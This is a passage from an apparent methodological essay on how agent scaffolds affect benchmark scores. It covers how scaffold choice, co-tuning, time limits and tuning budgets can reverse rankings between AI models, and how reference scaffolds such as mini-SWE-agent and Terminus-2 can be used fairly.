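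The study is a limited test of co-tuning. Lewis ran each model once per configuration, and Nemotron's gain in solved tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Some development runs used the same benchmark families as the evaluation. All four models are open and were run in a compressed four-bit form, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Since nobody tuned a rival scaffold on Devstral or Nemotron, the results show that the scaffold helped them, but not whether another might have suited them better.

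The automatically tuned scaffolds described earlier, from *Agentic Harness Engineering* and *VERSE*, also gave mixed results on new models. So tuning a scaffold on one model often helps another, but usually less than it helps the first, and occasionally it does harm. Even the helpful cases are a problem for comparisons, because the two models rarely gain the same amount.

### Three scaffolds on five models

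Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, set out to measure the effect of the scaffold by itself, and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. The study runs five models on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds:

- ReAct is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work among three roles. One breaks the task down, one carries out the parts, and one reviews progress and can ask for revisions.
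- Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan without tools, then gives the plan to a fresh prompt that carries it out.

The largest gap between scaffolds for a single model was 28 points. On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a multi-agent scaffold. On the same level, Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct by 19 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by only 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 2 for GPT-5.5, and the last two differences were not distinguishable from zero. The multi-agent scaffold's advantage therefore appeared in one model family, Claude. A statistical test of the interaction confirmed that the scaffold's effect differed between models.

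Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. On the easier level this held within the Claude family, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of the three. Stronger models may cope with a poor scaffold on easy questions but still lose many points on hard ones, so an evaluator can't assume scaffold choice will matter less as models improve.

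The most important caveat to the 28-point figure is a software defect. During the study, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own published client software could not read, and the request failed. The failures fell mostly on the Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. Counting those attempts as wrong gives Opus a gap of 14 points, and leaving them out gives 28. The 28-point gap is probably the more accurate measure of the scaffolds' effect, since the defect had nothing to do with them. But the errors occurred when the agent fetched web pages, so the remaining attempts may under-represent questions that depend on the web.

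The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a web search tool and an editor. Comparisons with ReAct, including the 28-point gap, therefore mix the effects of the agent loop and the tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs. That treats the models equally, but most people don't use them that way, and a written plan may well help more when the model can't reason at length.

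The defect did not affect GPT-5.5 or Gemini, so their scores are better for comparing rankings. Starace reports some of these Level 2 scores directly, and the rest can be calculated from the reported gaps.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | about 76% | 69% | GPT-5.5, by about 7 points |
| Planner-Actor-Rater | about 78% | 75% | GPT-5.5, by about 3 points |
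| Planner-then-executor | 82% | 86% | Gemini, by about 4 points |

The last two scaffolds have the same tools, so the leading model doesn't change between them because of different tools. But the differences there are small for 86 questions and might not appear again if the test were repeated.

With Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus's rank among the three flagship models depends on how the tester treats the defect. Opus comes first if the failed requests are left out and last if they count as wrong answers. A tester who published only one of these rankings would make the effect of this choice look like a difference between the models.

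### A real update in three scaffolds

*What Does a Harness Buy?* includes a case similar to the invented update at the start. It tests seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a shell. Two of the models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table shows how many of 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks each solved, averaged where there was more than one run.

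| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 22 | 23.5 | +3.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 20.5 | −3.3 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27 | +17.8 |

The update looks like a slight gain, a slight loss or a large gain, depending on the scaffold. The slight gain and slight loss are far too small to tell from chance on 45 tasks. The large gain, with OpenCode, is harder to dismiss because the new model solved 27 tasks in both of its runs. But the old model had only one OpenCode run, and if that run was unlucky, the difference is inflated. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone had tuned OpenCode on either model.

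A second pair of models gives firmer numbers because it also ran on 445 of the remaining tasks in the benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B beat the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by about 8 points in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, but by only 3.5 in OpenCode. OpenCode did not ask the newer model to continue when its reply hit the output length limit. 34 runs ended that way, and all but one failed. When the researchers raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, the number of solved attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That increase is not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that an ordinary setting hid over half of the difference between the two models.

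### Evidence that the scaffold matters little

The same study's main conclusion is nevertheless that scaffolds change scores less than most people think. No scaffold was consistently best across the seven models. Average scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, across four models on the 445 tasks, differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends long instructions and many tool definitions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends very little.

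The paper's most useful idea is to compare changing the scaffold with rerunning the agent unchanged. On the hard tasks, changing the scaffold reversed the pass-or-fail outcome on 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the agent unchanged also reversed 13%, and changing the model reversed 26%. Researchers who run each model-scaffold pair only once can easily mistake this ordinary variation for an effect of the scaffold. In one run on the 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference, but in another run the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other.

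However, comparing reversals ignores their direction. A 13% reversal rate could mean that 6 of 45 outcomes changed at random, in which case the gains and losses mostly cancel and the score barely moves. It could also mean that all 6 changed from pass to fail, which lowers the score by 13 points.

The averages over models can mislead in a similar way. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, and it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard ones. Effects like these cancel in an average but distort comparisons between models. The study presents them as exceptions specific to particular pairings and warns against assuming that a result for one model holds for another.

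Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found modest differences in scores. They ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. For a given model, the scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40. The finding about token use is solid, but the finding about scores is weaker because each task is worth 2 points and the test could easily miss a 5-point difference. Vats and Golev conclude that evaluators should compare pairs of model and scaffold.

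Some models may be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold than others. The tests in *What Does a Harness Buy?* partly support DeepSeek's own claim that V4.1-Flash performs well across eight scaffold configurations. The tests used two runs in each scaffold and rule out differences of more than about 3 points on the 445 coding tasks and more than 2 points on a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks. But the same model showed the 14-point gap on the 45 hard tasks. Its scores seem to be stable across scaffolds on tasks it can mostly do, and less so near the limit of its ability.

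A developer's native scaffold did not help its model much either. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of 391 tasks, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold and 19 to 23 in the other three. These results suggest that training a model inside a scaffold does not always make it depend heavily on that scaffold, although the scores of the fine-tuned open models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested fell far more when the models were moved to other scaffolds.

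Long product development doesn't necessarily raise scores, either. Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), whose work the study cites, ran 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with the same model. Scores didn't improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled. Many releases presumably aim at things a benchmark doesn't measure, such as convenience or safety. So months of work on a scaffold are a reason to suspect co-tuning, but they don't show how strong it is.

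### When the order of models changes

Suppose model B leads model A by *L* points in one scaffold. Moving to another scaffold changes B's score by *d*(B) and A's by *d*(A), so the new lead is

*L* + *d*(B) − *d*(A).

The difference *d*(B) − *d*(A) is the interaction defined earlier. The order reverses only if A's gain exceeds B's by more than *L*. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the interaction relative to the distance between the models.

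Several studies find that scaffolds have large effects on scores but leave rankings stable. According to Starace's summary, Ndzomga (2026) examined 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, and found that changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the rank order stable. On the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun and colleagues, 2026), the scores of twelve models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points, while those of one model in five scaffolds spanned only 4.9. Most of these scores came from single runs. When models are that far apart, a scaffold that helps some of them a few points more than others can't reorder many of them.

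The experiments above show how far leads move in practice. A positive lead means that the first model in the pair is ahead.

| Pair and test | Lead in one scaffold | Lead in another | Order | Tuning on one of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GAIA, high effort | +30.3 | +13.2 | Same | Yes, DeepSeek |
| gpt-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AppWorld, high effort | −13.8 | −28.0 | Same | Yes, DeepSeek |
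| Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GAIA2 | +23.0 | +26.4 | Same | Yes, Opus |
| Qwen3.8 and Devstral, 169 coding tasks | +5.9 | +0.6 | Same | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 445 coding tasks | about +8 | +3.5 | Same | None known |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5, GAIA Level 2 | about −7 | +4 | Reversed | None known |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4-Preview, 45 hard coding tasks | −10.0 | +10.0 | Reversed | None known |
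| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 hard coding tasks | −3.3 | +17.8 | Reversed | None known |

All three reversals happened between models within about 10 points of each other in the first scaffold, and none involved known co-tuning. In the three rows with co-tuning, the lead moved by 3 to 17 points, but the models were too far apart for the order to change. A shift of 17 points would reverse most of the closer pairs in the table. The range is wide because it rests on two studies, one of them with single runs, and neither measured co-tuning properly by tuning a scaffold on each model with equal effort and then swapping the scaffolds.

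The smallest interactions come from large sets of fairly routine tasks with generous limits. On the 445 coding tasks, four models kept the same order in all three scaffolds. Two of the three reversals come from the 45 hardest tasks. The small sample explains some of this, since each task is worth over 2 points. Hard tasks also produce longer runs, which give a scaffold's memory handling and limits more chances to affect the result.

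A time limit can change how models rank even when the scaffold design hardly matters. In Lewis's test, which had a 480-second limit, Qwen3.8 solved fewer tasks than Qwen3.6 in both configurations, whereas Qwen3.8-27B beat Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in every scaffold tested in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. The tests differ in other ways, including how the models were compressed, but the time limit is a likely reason for the reversal. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B activates only a small part of its network for each token, so it can run faster than a dense model such as Qwen3.8, which uses its whole network. Someone who saw only Lewis's results could conclude that the newer model was worse than the older one.

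Stable leaderboard rankings are therefore weak evidence that a scaffold can measure an update reliably. Most of that stability comes from pairs of models with very different scores, while an update usually involves two versions of the same model with similar scores. If the new version is 5 points better, several of the shifts in the table would be large enough to hide the improvement or make it look like a loss. If it is 30 points better, a poorly fitting scaffold will probably still show an improvement, but may get its size wrong by half.

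## Option one: testing every model on one fixed reference scaffold

A tester who runs an old model A and a new model B in the same reference scaffold R, with the same tasks and limits, learns how far apart they are under those conditions. Reading the result as a difference in capability takes a further assumption, which shows up when each score is split into three parts:

S(m, h) = c(m) + s(h) + f(m, h)

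Here c(m) is the model's average score over some chosen set of scaffolds, s(h) is the amount by which scaffold h raises or lowers scores in general, and f(m, h) is the fit, the extra gain or loss for this particular pairing. When both models run in R, the general effect s(R) cancels out:

S(B, R) − S(A, R) = [c(B) − c(A)] + [f(B, R) − f(A, R)]

The second bracket is the model–scaffold interaction, this time between R and the average scaffold. The measured difference approximates the difference in capability only if this bracket is close to zero.

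In the invented update from the start, A averages 54 over the three scaffolds and B averages 60, a difference of 6 points. The difference on R is also 6, so the second bracket is zero. The bracket is −12 on scaffold a, which turns the gain into a 6-point loss, and +12 on scaffold b. A tester who has run only R can't calculate the bracket, because one scaffold gives no information about fit.

A scaffold can have a large effect on models' scores without changing the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues cite results on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models in shared scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold called SWE-agent and 34% in the project's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in each scaffold. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so the gap between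 it and each of the other two changed by about 14 points.

### Why testers hold the scaffold fixed

Using the same scaffold for every model rules out many explanations for a score difference, such as one scaffold rejecting a malformed tool call that another would have repaired. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* to argue that comparisons between models need a shared framework. The framework would fix how the software calls the model, stores the history and reads tool calls, while each benchmark kept its own tasks and tools. They limit this claim to controlled comparisons of models, and think products such as Claude Code should keep changing their scaffolds because a product test answers a different question.

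Zhu and colleagues compare their framework to a wind tunnel, which holds air speed and temperature constant so that engineers can measure the effect of a wing's shape. The analogy supports testing under fixed conditions, but it also shows their limit, since the wing that performs better at one speed may perform worse at another. Their comparison with graphics cards tested on a common platform is weaker, because cards from different makers can't share a driver. Part of the platform therefore comes from the maker, much like a native scaffold.

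A fixed scaffold also makes it harder to tune to the test, which Epoch AI warns about. If someone tries 20 equally good prompts on the new model, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the top-scoring prompt will look almost 4 points better than the average through luck alone.

A fixed scaffold also keeps costs down, because each new model needs one run of the benchmark and no tuning. Outsiders can repeat the run if the scaffold is public. When SWE-bench (2025) tested GPT-5-mini in its minimal scaffold, it put the cost of reproducing the result at $18.

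The programmer Simon Willison writes that using the same system prompt for every model is important for fairness, but doesn't measure the quality of different scaffolds or optimised prompts. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code, rather than a fixed scaffold, to assess what the best agents can do.

### mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2

Two widely used reference scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2, differ noticeably despite their shared purpose. mini-SWE-agent comes from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench and has a core of about 100 lines of code. Terminus-2 is the reference agent for Terminal-Bench. The table draws on mini-SWE-agent's package page, *Mini SWE Agent*, and on *Terminus-2*, from the documentation for Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench.

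| | mini-SWE-agent | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.3.0 | 2.0.0 in a recent Harbor job log |
| How the model acts | Separate shell commands, each in a new process | Keystrokes in one continuing terminal session |
| Form of an action | Tool call on SWE-bench since version 2 | JSON text by default, or XML |
| Long runs | Keeps the whole history | Summarises when fewer than 8,000 tokens are free |

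SWE-bench uses one mini-SWE-agent configuration for all models on its "bash only" leaderboard and prints the version number beside each result. Its maintainers say they don't tune the configuration for higher scores, and only make general fixes to the software and clarify the prompt where needed. Epoch AI reports that all current results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, also come from mini-SWE-agent. DeepSWE counts timeouts and overfull context windows as failures, while faults at the model's provider don't count.

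Terminus-2, which Harbor calls a "neutral test bed", adds context management to the basic agent loop. When space runs short, one call summarises the conversation, a second generates questions about missing information from the summary alone, and a third answers them from the full history. Models that work well from summaries may gain more from this than others.

### Equal treatment in a scaffold tuned on one model

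The main objection to a fixed scaffold is that using it for every model is still unfair if engineers tuned it on one of them, as they did with scaffold A in the invented update.

Zhu and colleagues recognise the problem in commercial products, writing that when a company runs a rival's model in its own scaffold, the test measures how well that model works with software designed for another. But they require only that each choice in their own framework be fixed and applied identically, and scaffold a also meets that condition. They recommend smolagents, an open-source scaffold from Hugging Face, as the reference. Its instructions run to about 2,000 words, including worked examples and a planning procedure. These instructions might suit most models equally well, but using them for every model can't establish that.

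They also suggest that researchers could write custom scaffolds and still get directly comparable scores if the scaffolds share the same interface, tool handling and memory format. This seems too optimistic. A scaffold could meet all three conditions and still include the instruction to make at least 50 tool calls, which helped Claude models and harmed Gemini and Grok in the AWS tests.

### Whether a minimal scaffold is neutral

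One reply to the objection is to make the reference scaffold as small as possible. A loop with one tool and a short prompt has little room for fixes aimed at a particular model's habits. A small scaffold doesn't necessarily perform worse, either. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, mini-SWE-agent nearly matched the much larger Claude Code on average.

But a small scaffold still favours models that need little help. mini-SWE-agent's developers say that in 2024 they put a lot of effort into special tools and interfaces, and that a year later more capable models no longer needed much of this. An older model that did need that help loses more in a minimal scaffold. In the earlier example of context resets, a minimal reference scaffold would show the full improvement of 20 points, while one with resets would show only 5. A minimal scaffold therefore tends to show all of the progress between models,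 including progress that users of a good product had already received through its scaffold, whereas a scaffold tuned on the old model tends to hide progress.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models of similar strength. GPT-5.4 came first in their minimal scaffold, with 55.0% against 52.5% for GLM-5.1. When they added self-checking, error recovery and memory management, GLM-5.1 came first, with 65.5% against 63.5%. These leads are small for 100 tasks and two runs, so chance may explain the change in ranking, but GLM-5.1 appeared to benefit more from the added features.

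Even the simplest scaffold has to specify how the model requests an action. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because version 1 extracted commands from the model's text and version 2 uses tool calls. A model trained heavily on tool calls may have done worse under version 1 solely because of this difference.

Training can also give a model an advantage on the reference scaffold. Terminus-2 can save its transcripts as training data, and a model trained on them will have practised its JSON format. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminus-2 as model-agnostic and uses it to compare successive versions of a model during training. That is reasonable if the training transcripts came from other scaffolds, but if they came from Terminus-2, some of the measured progress could be familiarity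 with the format. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses Terminus-2 by default but tests one rival model, Nex-N1, in OpenHands, to match that model's own technical report and "ensure a fair comparison". The exception is understandable, but the comparison with Nex-N1 no longer uses a fixed scaffold.

Time limits can be a larger problem than any of this. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench in both Codex and Terminus-2. Under the standard limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and the smaller GPT 5.4 mini about 30 points lower. With 32 times as long, most of the gap between scaffolds closed for GPT 5.4, and it shrank to 5 points for GPT 5.4 mini, so Codex's advantage had mainly been speed. Moving from Codex to Terminus-2 widened the gap between the two models by about 10 points under the standard limits,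 but changed it by 5 points at most under the longer one. More time therefore removed at least half of the interaction between model and scaffold here, without any change to the scaffold's design.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes another way to make a scaffold more neutral. Its scaffold is a simple loop that offers both an editing tool in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's style, so that models from either company have a familiar tool. This probably makes the scaffold fit those two families better. It does less for others, such as Grok-4.20, which the AWS researchers found worked better with separate tools for viewing and editing. Epoch AI has also added native OpenAI tools that only OpenAI's newer models receive, so the reference scaffold now varies slightly from model to model.

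Some settings can't be the same for every model. In its 2025 test, SWE-bench ran Claude Sonnet 4 at a temperature of zero to minimize randomness, but the GPT-5 models have no such setting. Connecting to every model in the same way can also do harm. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own connection software and the common OpenAI-style one. A sensible rule is to keep the instructions, available actions and limits the same for every model, and to follow each provider's documentation for the connection. Testers should write the rule down before they see any scores.

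### Developing the reference on other models

A reference scaffold also needs some development, if only to find bugs, and the choice of models for that work affects its neutrality. In the earlier table of four edits, an engineer who looked only at model A moved the comparison 5 points in A's favour. If the engineer runs both models and keeps an edit only when neither gets worse, that leaves edits 1 and 2. A then gains 5 points and B gains 2, so the bias falls to 3 points. If the engineer instead keeps every edit that raises the average of the two, that leaves edits 1, 2 and 4. Both models then gain 4 points and the bias disappears.

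Developing the reference scaffold on a group of models usually won't remove the tuning advantage completely, and it protects only the models in that group. If the group holds only last year's models, the engineer will still keep workarounds for weaknesses they all share, and next year's model will be tested with those workarounds. Testers can rarely include both the old and new versions of a model, because the new one often doesn't exist yet when the scaffold is being developed.

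A team can instead develop the scaffold on a model outside the comparison. This removes direct co-tuning, but models from one developer often share habits, so a scaffold developed on Claude Haiku may still favor Claude Opus over Gemini. Shared habits matter less when comparing an old and a new version within one family, because they affect both versions alike and their effect largely cancels. A team comparing two Claude versions would do better to debug its reference scaffold on a Gemini or open model than on the older Claude.

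Whatever they choose, developers can publish a tuning history. It should name the models whose runs they read, the tasks they used and the number of rounds, along with rejected edits such as edit 4, which leave no trace in the finished scaffold. Readers could then see which model the scaffold probably favours, though the bias would remain. Current records are less informative. Epoch AI's public log gives each change a date and version number, and its entry for February 12, 2026 notes a major upgrade after which scores rose significantly, but it doesn't identify the models whose failures prompted the upgrade. SWE-bench promises to make only general fixes, but deciding which fixes are general also involves unrecorded judgements, since a "clarification" of the prompt may address one model's misunderstanding.

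### Using more than one reference

Running both models in two or three reference scaffolds is the only one of these replies that measures how much the gap between the models depends on the scaffold. If B leads A by 6 points in one scaffold and by 7 in another, the choice of scaffold hardly matters. If B leads by 6 in one and trails by 3 in the other, the effect of updating from A to B depends on the scaffold, and no single figure describes it.

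Agreement between scaffolds is good evidence only if they differ in ways that could plausibly affect the results. Two bash-only loops with slightly different prompts will tend to agree, and both will favour a model that needs little help. mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2 make a better pair because they differ in how the model acts, how it formats its actions and how they handle a long history. A third scaffold with an explicit planning step would test something neither of them covers. Each additional scaffold requires another full set of runs, and testers should name the main one in advance, or they could pick whichever gives the result they prefer.

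A scaffold is reasonably neutral for comparing A and B if nobody used either model's runs to adjust it, both models can issue valid actions in it, its limits rarely end a run, and the difference between the models is similar on a second, dissimilar scaffold. It doesn't have to be the best scaffold for either model.

### Replacing an ageing reference

A frozen scaffold becomes less neutral over time. Developers train new models on new tool formats, and these models work for longer, so they run into limits that once seemed generous. Eventually the scaffold suits the models that were current when it was frozen better than it suits new ones. Replacing it then makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

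Zhu and colleagues recommend numbering versions and not directly comparing scores across them. That is safe, but it leaves someone tracking several years of progress with separate sets of scores that can't be directly compared. Epoch AI reran key models after its February 2026 upgrade, and its default graph now shows only results from the new version onwards.

To join the pieces, testers need models that have run on both versions of the reference scaffold. They calculate how much each of these models' scores changed from the old reference R₁ to the new reference R₂. If three models gain 4, 5 and 6 points, adding 5 to the other old scores is a fair approximation. If they gain 0, 5 and 10, the average is still 5, but any converted score could be wrong by about 5 points in either direction, which is as large as the score change from many updates.

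A high rank correlation doesn't solve this. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents before and after repairs to 28 of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The tasks changed here and not the scaffolds, but the problem of linking the scores is the same. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. A straight line through the results gave a conversion formula:

New score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

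Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points higher than this formula predicts and rose three places. Someone who converted its old score instead of rerunning the model would have missed that.

METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, made both kinds of change in January 2026, when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the old series.

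Because the tasks and the software changed together, the new estimates alone couldn't show which of the two had moved a score. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks in both systems:

| Model | Vivaria, minutes | Inspect, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
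| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 1.3 times o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times in Inspect. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but when METR compared the systems task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. On the new tasks, the two systems gave nearly the same results, with 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR concludes that most of the changes in its estimates came from the new tasks and from chance, and only a small share from the move to Inspect. Its check of five models supports this on average, but is too small to give a reliable correction for any one of the 19 models that METR did not rerun.

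### Models that testers can't rerun

METR skipped some models because they were far from the best of their time and would hardly have affected the trend. Others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the part of the scaffold that handles tool calls.

For these three, METR kept the old estimates and fitted a trend through the old and new figures together. In this combined trend, the time horizon doubles about every 196 days, the same as in the original. The three earliest points are identical in both trends and strongly influence the slope, which makes the match less reassuring. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days in the new trend, down from 165 in the original. The new estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower than the old ones, while GPT-5's was 55% higher, so no single correction factor would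 have worked for the models that METR left out.

Testers can do more if they act before a model is withdrawn. Before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, METR ran both on the new tasks in Vivaria. Those results used a different scaffold from the new series, but they are more useful than the old scores because they used the same tasks. A good time to run a model on a draft of the next reference scaffold is therefore when its developer announces that it will be retired. Models with downloadable weights are easier because testers can keep a copy.

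If the model has already gone, a third model M that ran on both versions can serve as a link:

Estimated B − A = [S(B, R₂) − S(M, R₂)] + [S(M, R₁) − S(A, R₁)]

Suppose A scored 40 on the old reference scaffold before A was withdrawn, M scored 50 on the old scaffold and 54 on the new one, and B scored 62 on the new one. B's estimated lead over A is (62 − 54) + (50 − 40) = 18 points, whereas subtracting A's old score directly from B's new score gives 22. The estimate assumes that A would have gained the same 4 points as M from the new scaffold. Repeating the calculation with several linking models shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

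An old model that can't produce the new tool format needs a translator, a small program that reads commands from the model's text and passes them on as tool calls. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that reproduces the mini-SWE-agent loop, lets testers choose the action format for this kind of test and uses tool calls by default. The translator slightly changes the old model's scaffold, so testers should first run a model that can use both formats and measure how much its score changes. If the change is large, the old model's score belongs in the old series. It shouldn't be entered in the new series as a zero, because that would count the model's failure to produce the format as a lack of ability.

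## Option two: giving each model its best scaffold

To find out how well each model can perform, a tester tries several scaffolds on the old model A and several on the new model B, then compares each model's highest score. Nobody can try every possible scaffold, so each of these scores is a lower bound on what the model can reach.

Let C(m) be the score that model m would reach in the best scaffold anyone could build under the same limits, and g(m) the shortfall that remains after tuning. Leaving chance aside for now, the tester finds

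L(m) = C(m) − g(m),

where g(m) is zero or more. The difference between two lower bounds is then

L(B) − L(A) = [C(B) − C(A)] − [g(B) − g(A)].

The shortfalls cancel only if they are about the same size. In the invented update from the start, a tester who tries scaffolds R and a on the new model, B, but never builds b, finds a best score of 56 for B and 60 for A, so the update looks like a 4-point loss. A tester who builds b reports a 10-point gain. All of these scores are valid lower bounds, but the first tester's bound for B is 14 points lower than the second's.

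Testers can't observe how far each model's score falls short of what its best scaffold would achieve, so they try to put comparable effort into tuning each scaffold. The shortfalls may still differ, but they are likely to if the effort is very unequal.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends labelling a comparison between separately optimised setups as a system-to-system or strong-elicitation comparison, and reporting the effort put into each setup. If a score is still rising as the budget grows, evaluators should describe it as performance under that scaffold and budget. OpenAI cites a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit.

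The playbook says that building a scaffold for each task and system would be ideal for elicitation but is impractical. For comparing coding agents, it suggests a shared open-source scaffold such as Codex CLI. Codex CLI is OpenAI's native scaffold, so a tester who uses it should check that it doesn't favour OpenAI's models.

### Equalising the tuning budget

A tuning budget has several parts, and equal amounts of each can still mean unequal help.

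| Part of the budget | Equal treatment | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate scaffolds | Try the same number on each model | One candidate may be a reworded sentence and another a new agent loop |
| Attempts | Run each candidate equally often on each task | Scores of an erratic model stay noisier, so the choice is less reliable |
| Engineer time | Spend the same hours on each model | The engineers may know one model's habits much better |
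| Development tasks | Use the same tasks for both | If A already solves 90% of them, its few failures offer little to learn from |
| Token limits | Set the same limits for tuning and testing | A wordier model gets fewer complete runs |

Money is a convenient single unit for tuning budgets, but equal budgets can hide price differences between models. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) gave coding agents $5, $10 or $25 to improve another agent, then froze the edited agent and ran it on separate test tasks. The agent being improved always used the same model, gpt-5.4-mini. If a tester instead gave $25 each to two models, and one cost three times as much to run, the cheaper model would get about three times as many practice runs.

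A team that fixes the total budget must also decide how to use it. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) distinguishes three uses: analysing failures more deeply, evaluating each candidate more extensively, or running more rounds. In its experiments, the quality of the diagnosis was the bottleneck, since extra evaluations and rounds helped only when the tuning agent could propose good candidates. If a team reads A's transcripts closely but uses B's share to rerun mediocre candidates, B gets less help from the same budget. The team should therefore use the same procedure for both models, as well as the same budget.

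Even an identical procedure may help one model more than the other. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks". Its protocol has researchers set a baseline and run a pilot study first. For a comparison, that would mean running a pilot on each model.

Alternatively, testers can give both models the same stopping rule and let the hours differ. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines recommend that evaluators work through failures on a development set. Evaluators first fix or patch every "spurious" failure, such as a software bug that cuts off the task instructions. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the top five causes if new ones keep emerging. One model might take two days to reach that point and another two weeks. A shared stopping rule comes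 closer than equal hours to leaving both models equally far short of their best performance, but it depends on judging which failures are major and which are spurious. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses, so testers would do well to report the hours alongside the rule.

Researchers had trouble with unequal tuning long before they built agents. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2018) found that the LSTM, the standard older design, beat newer designs that had seemed to improve on it once all of them were tuned with the same automatic method. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score at each tuning budget. Doing the same for scaffolds would show whether one model leads at every budget or only at the one the tester chose.

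### Why equal budgets can favour the older model

People have usually spent months improving the scaffolds for an existing model, so giving each model an equal tuning budget from now on doesn't remove that head start.

Suppose models A and B could both reach 70% with their best scaffolds. Both score 50% in an untuned scaffold, and every two weeks of tuning halves the remaining gap to 70%. Engineers have already spent six weeks tuning for A, which has cut its gap from 20 points to 2.5. If a tester now gives each model two more weeks of tuning, A rises to 68.75% and B to 60%, so B looks almost 9 points worse even though both models have the same ceiling.

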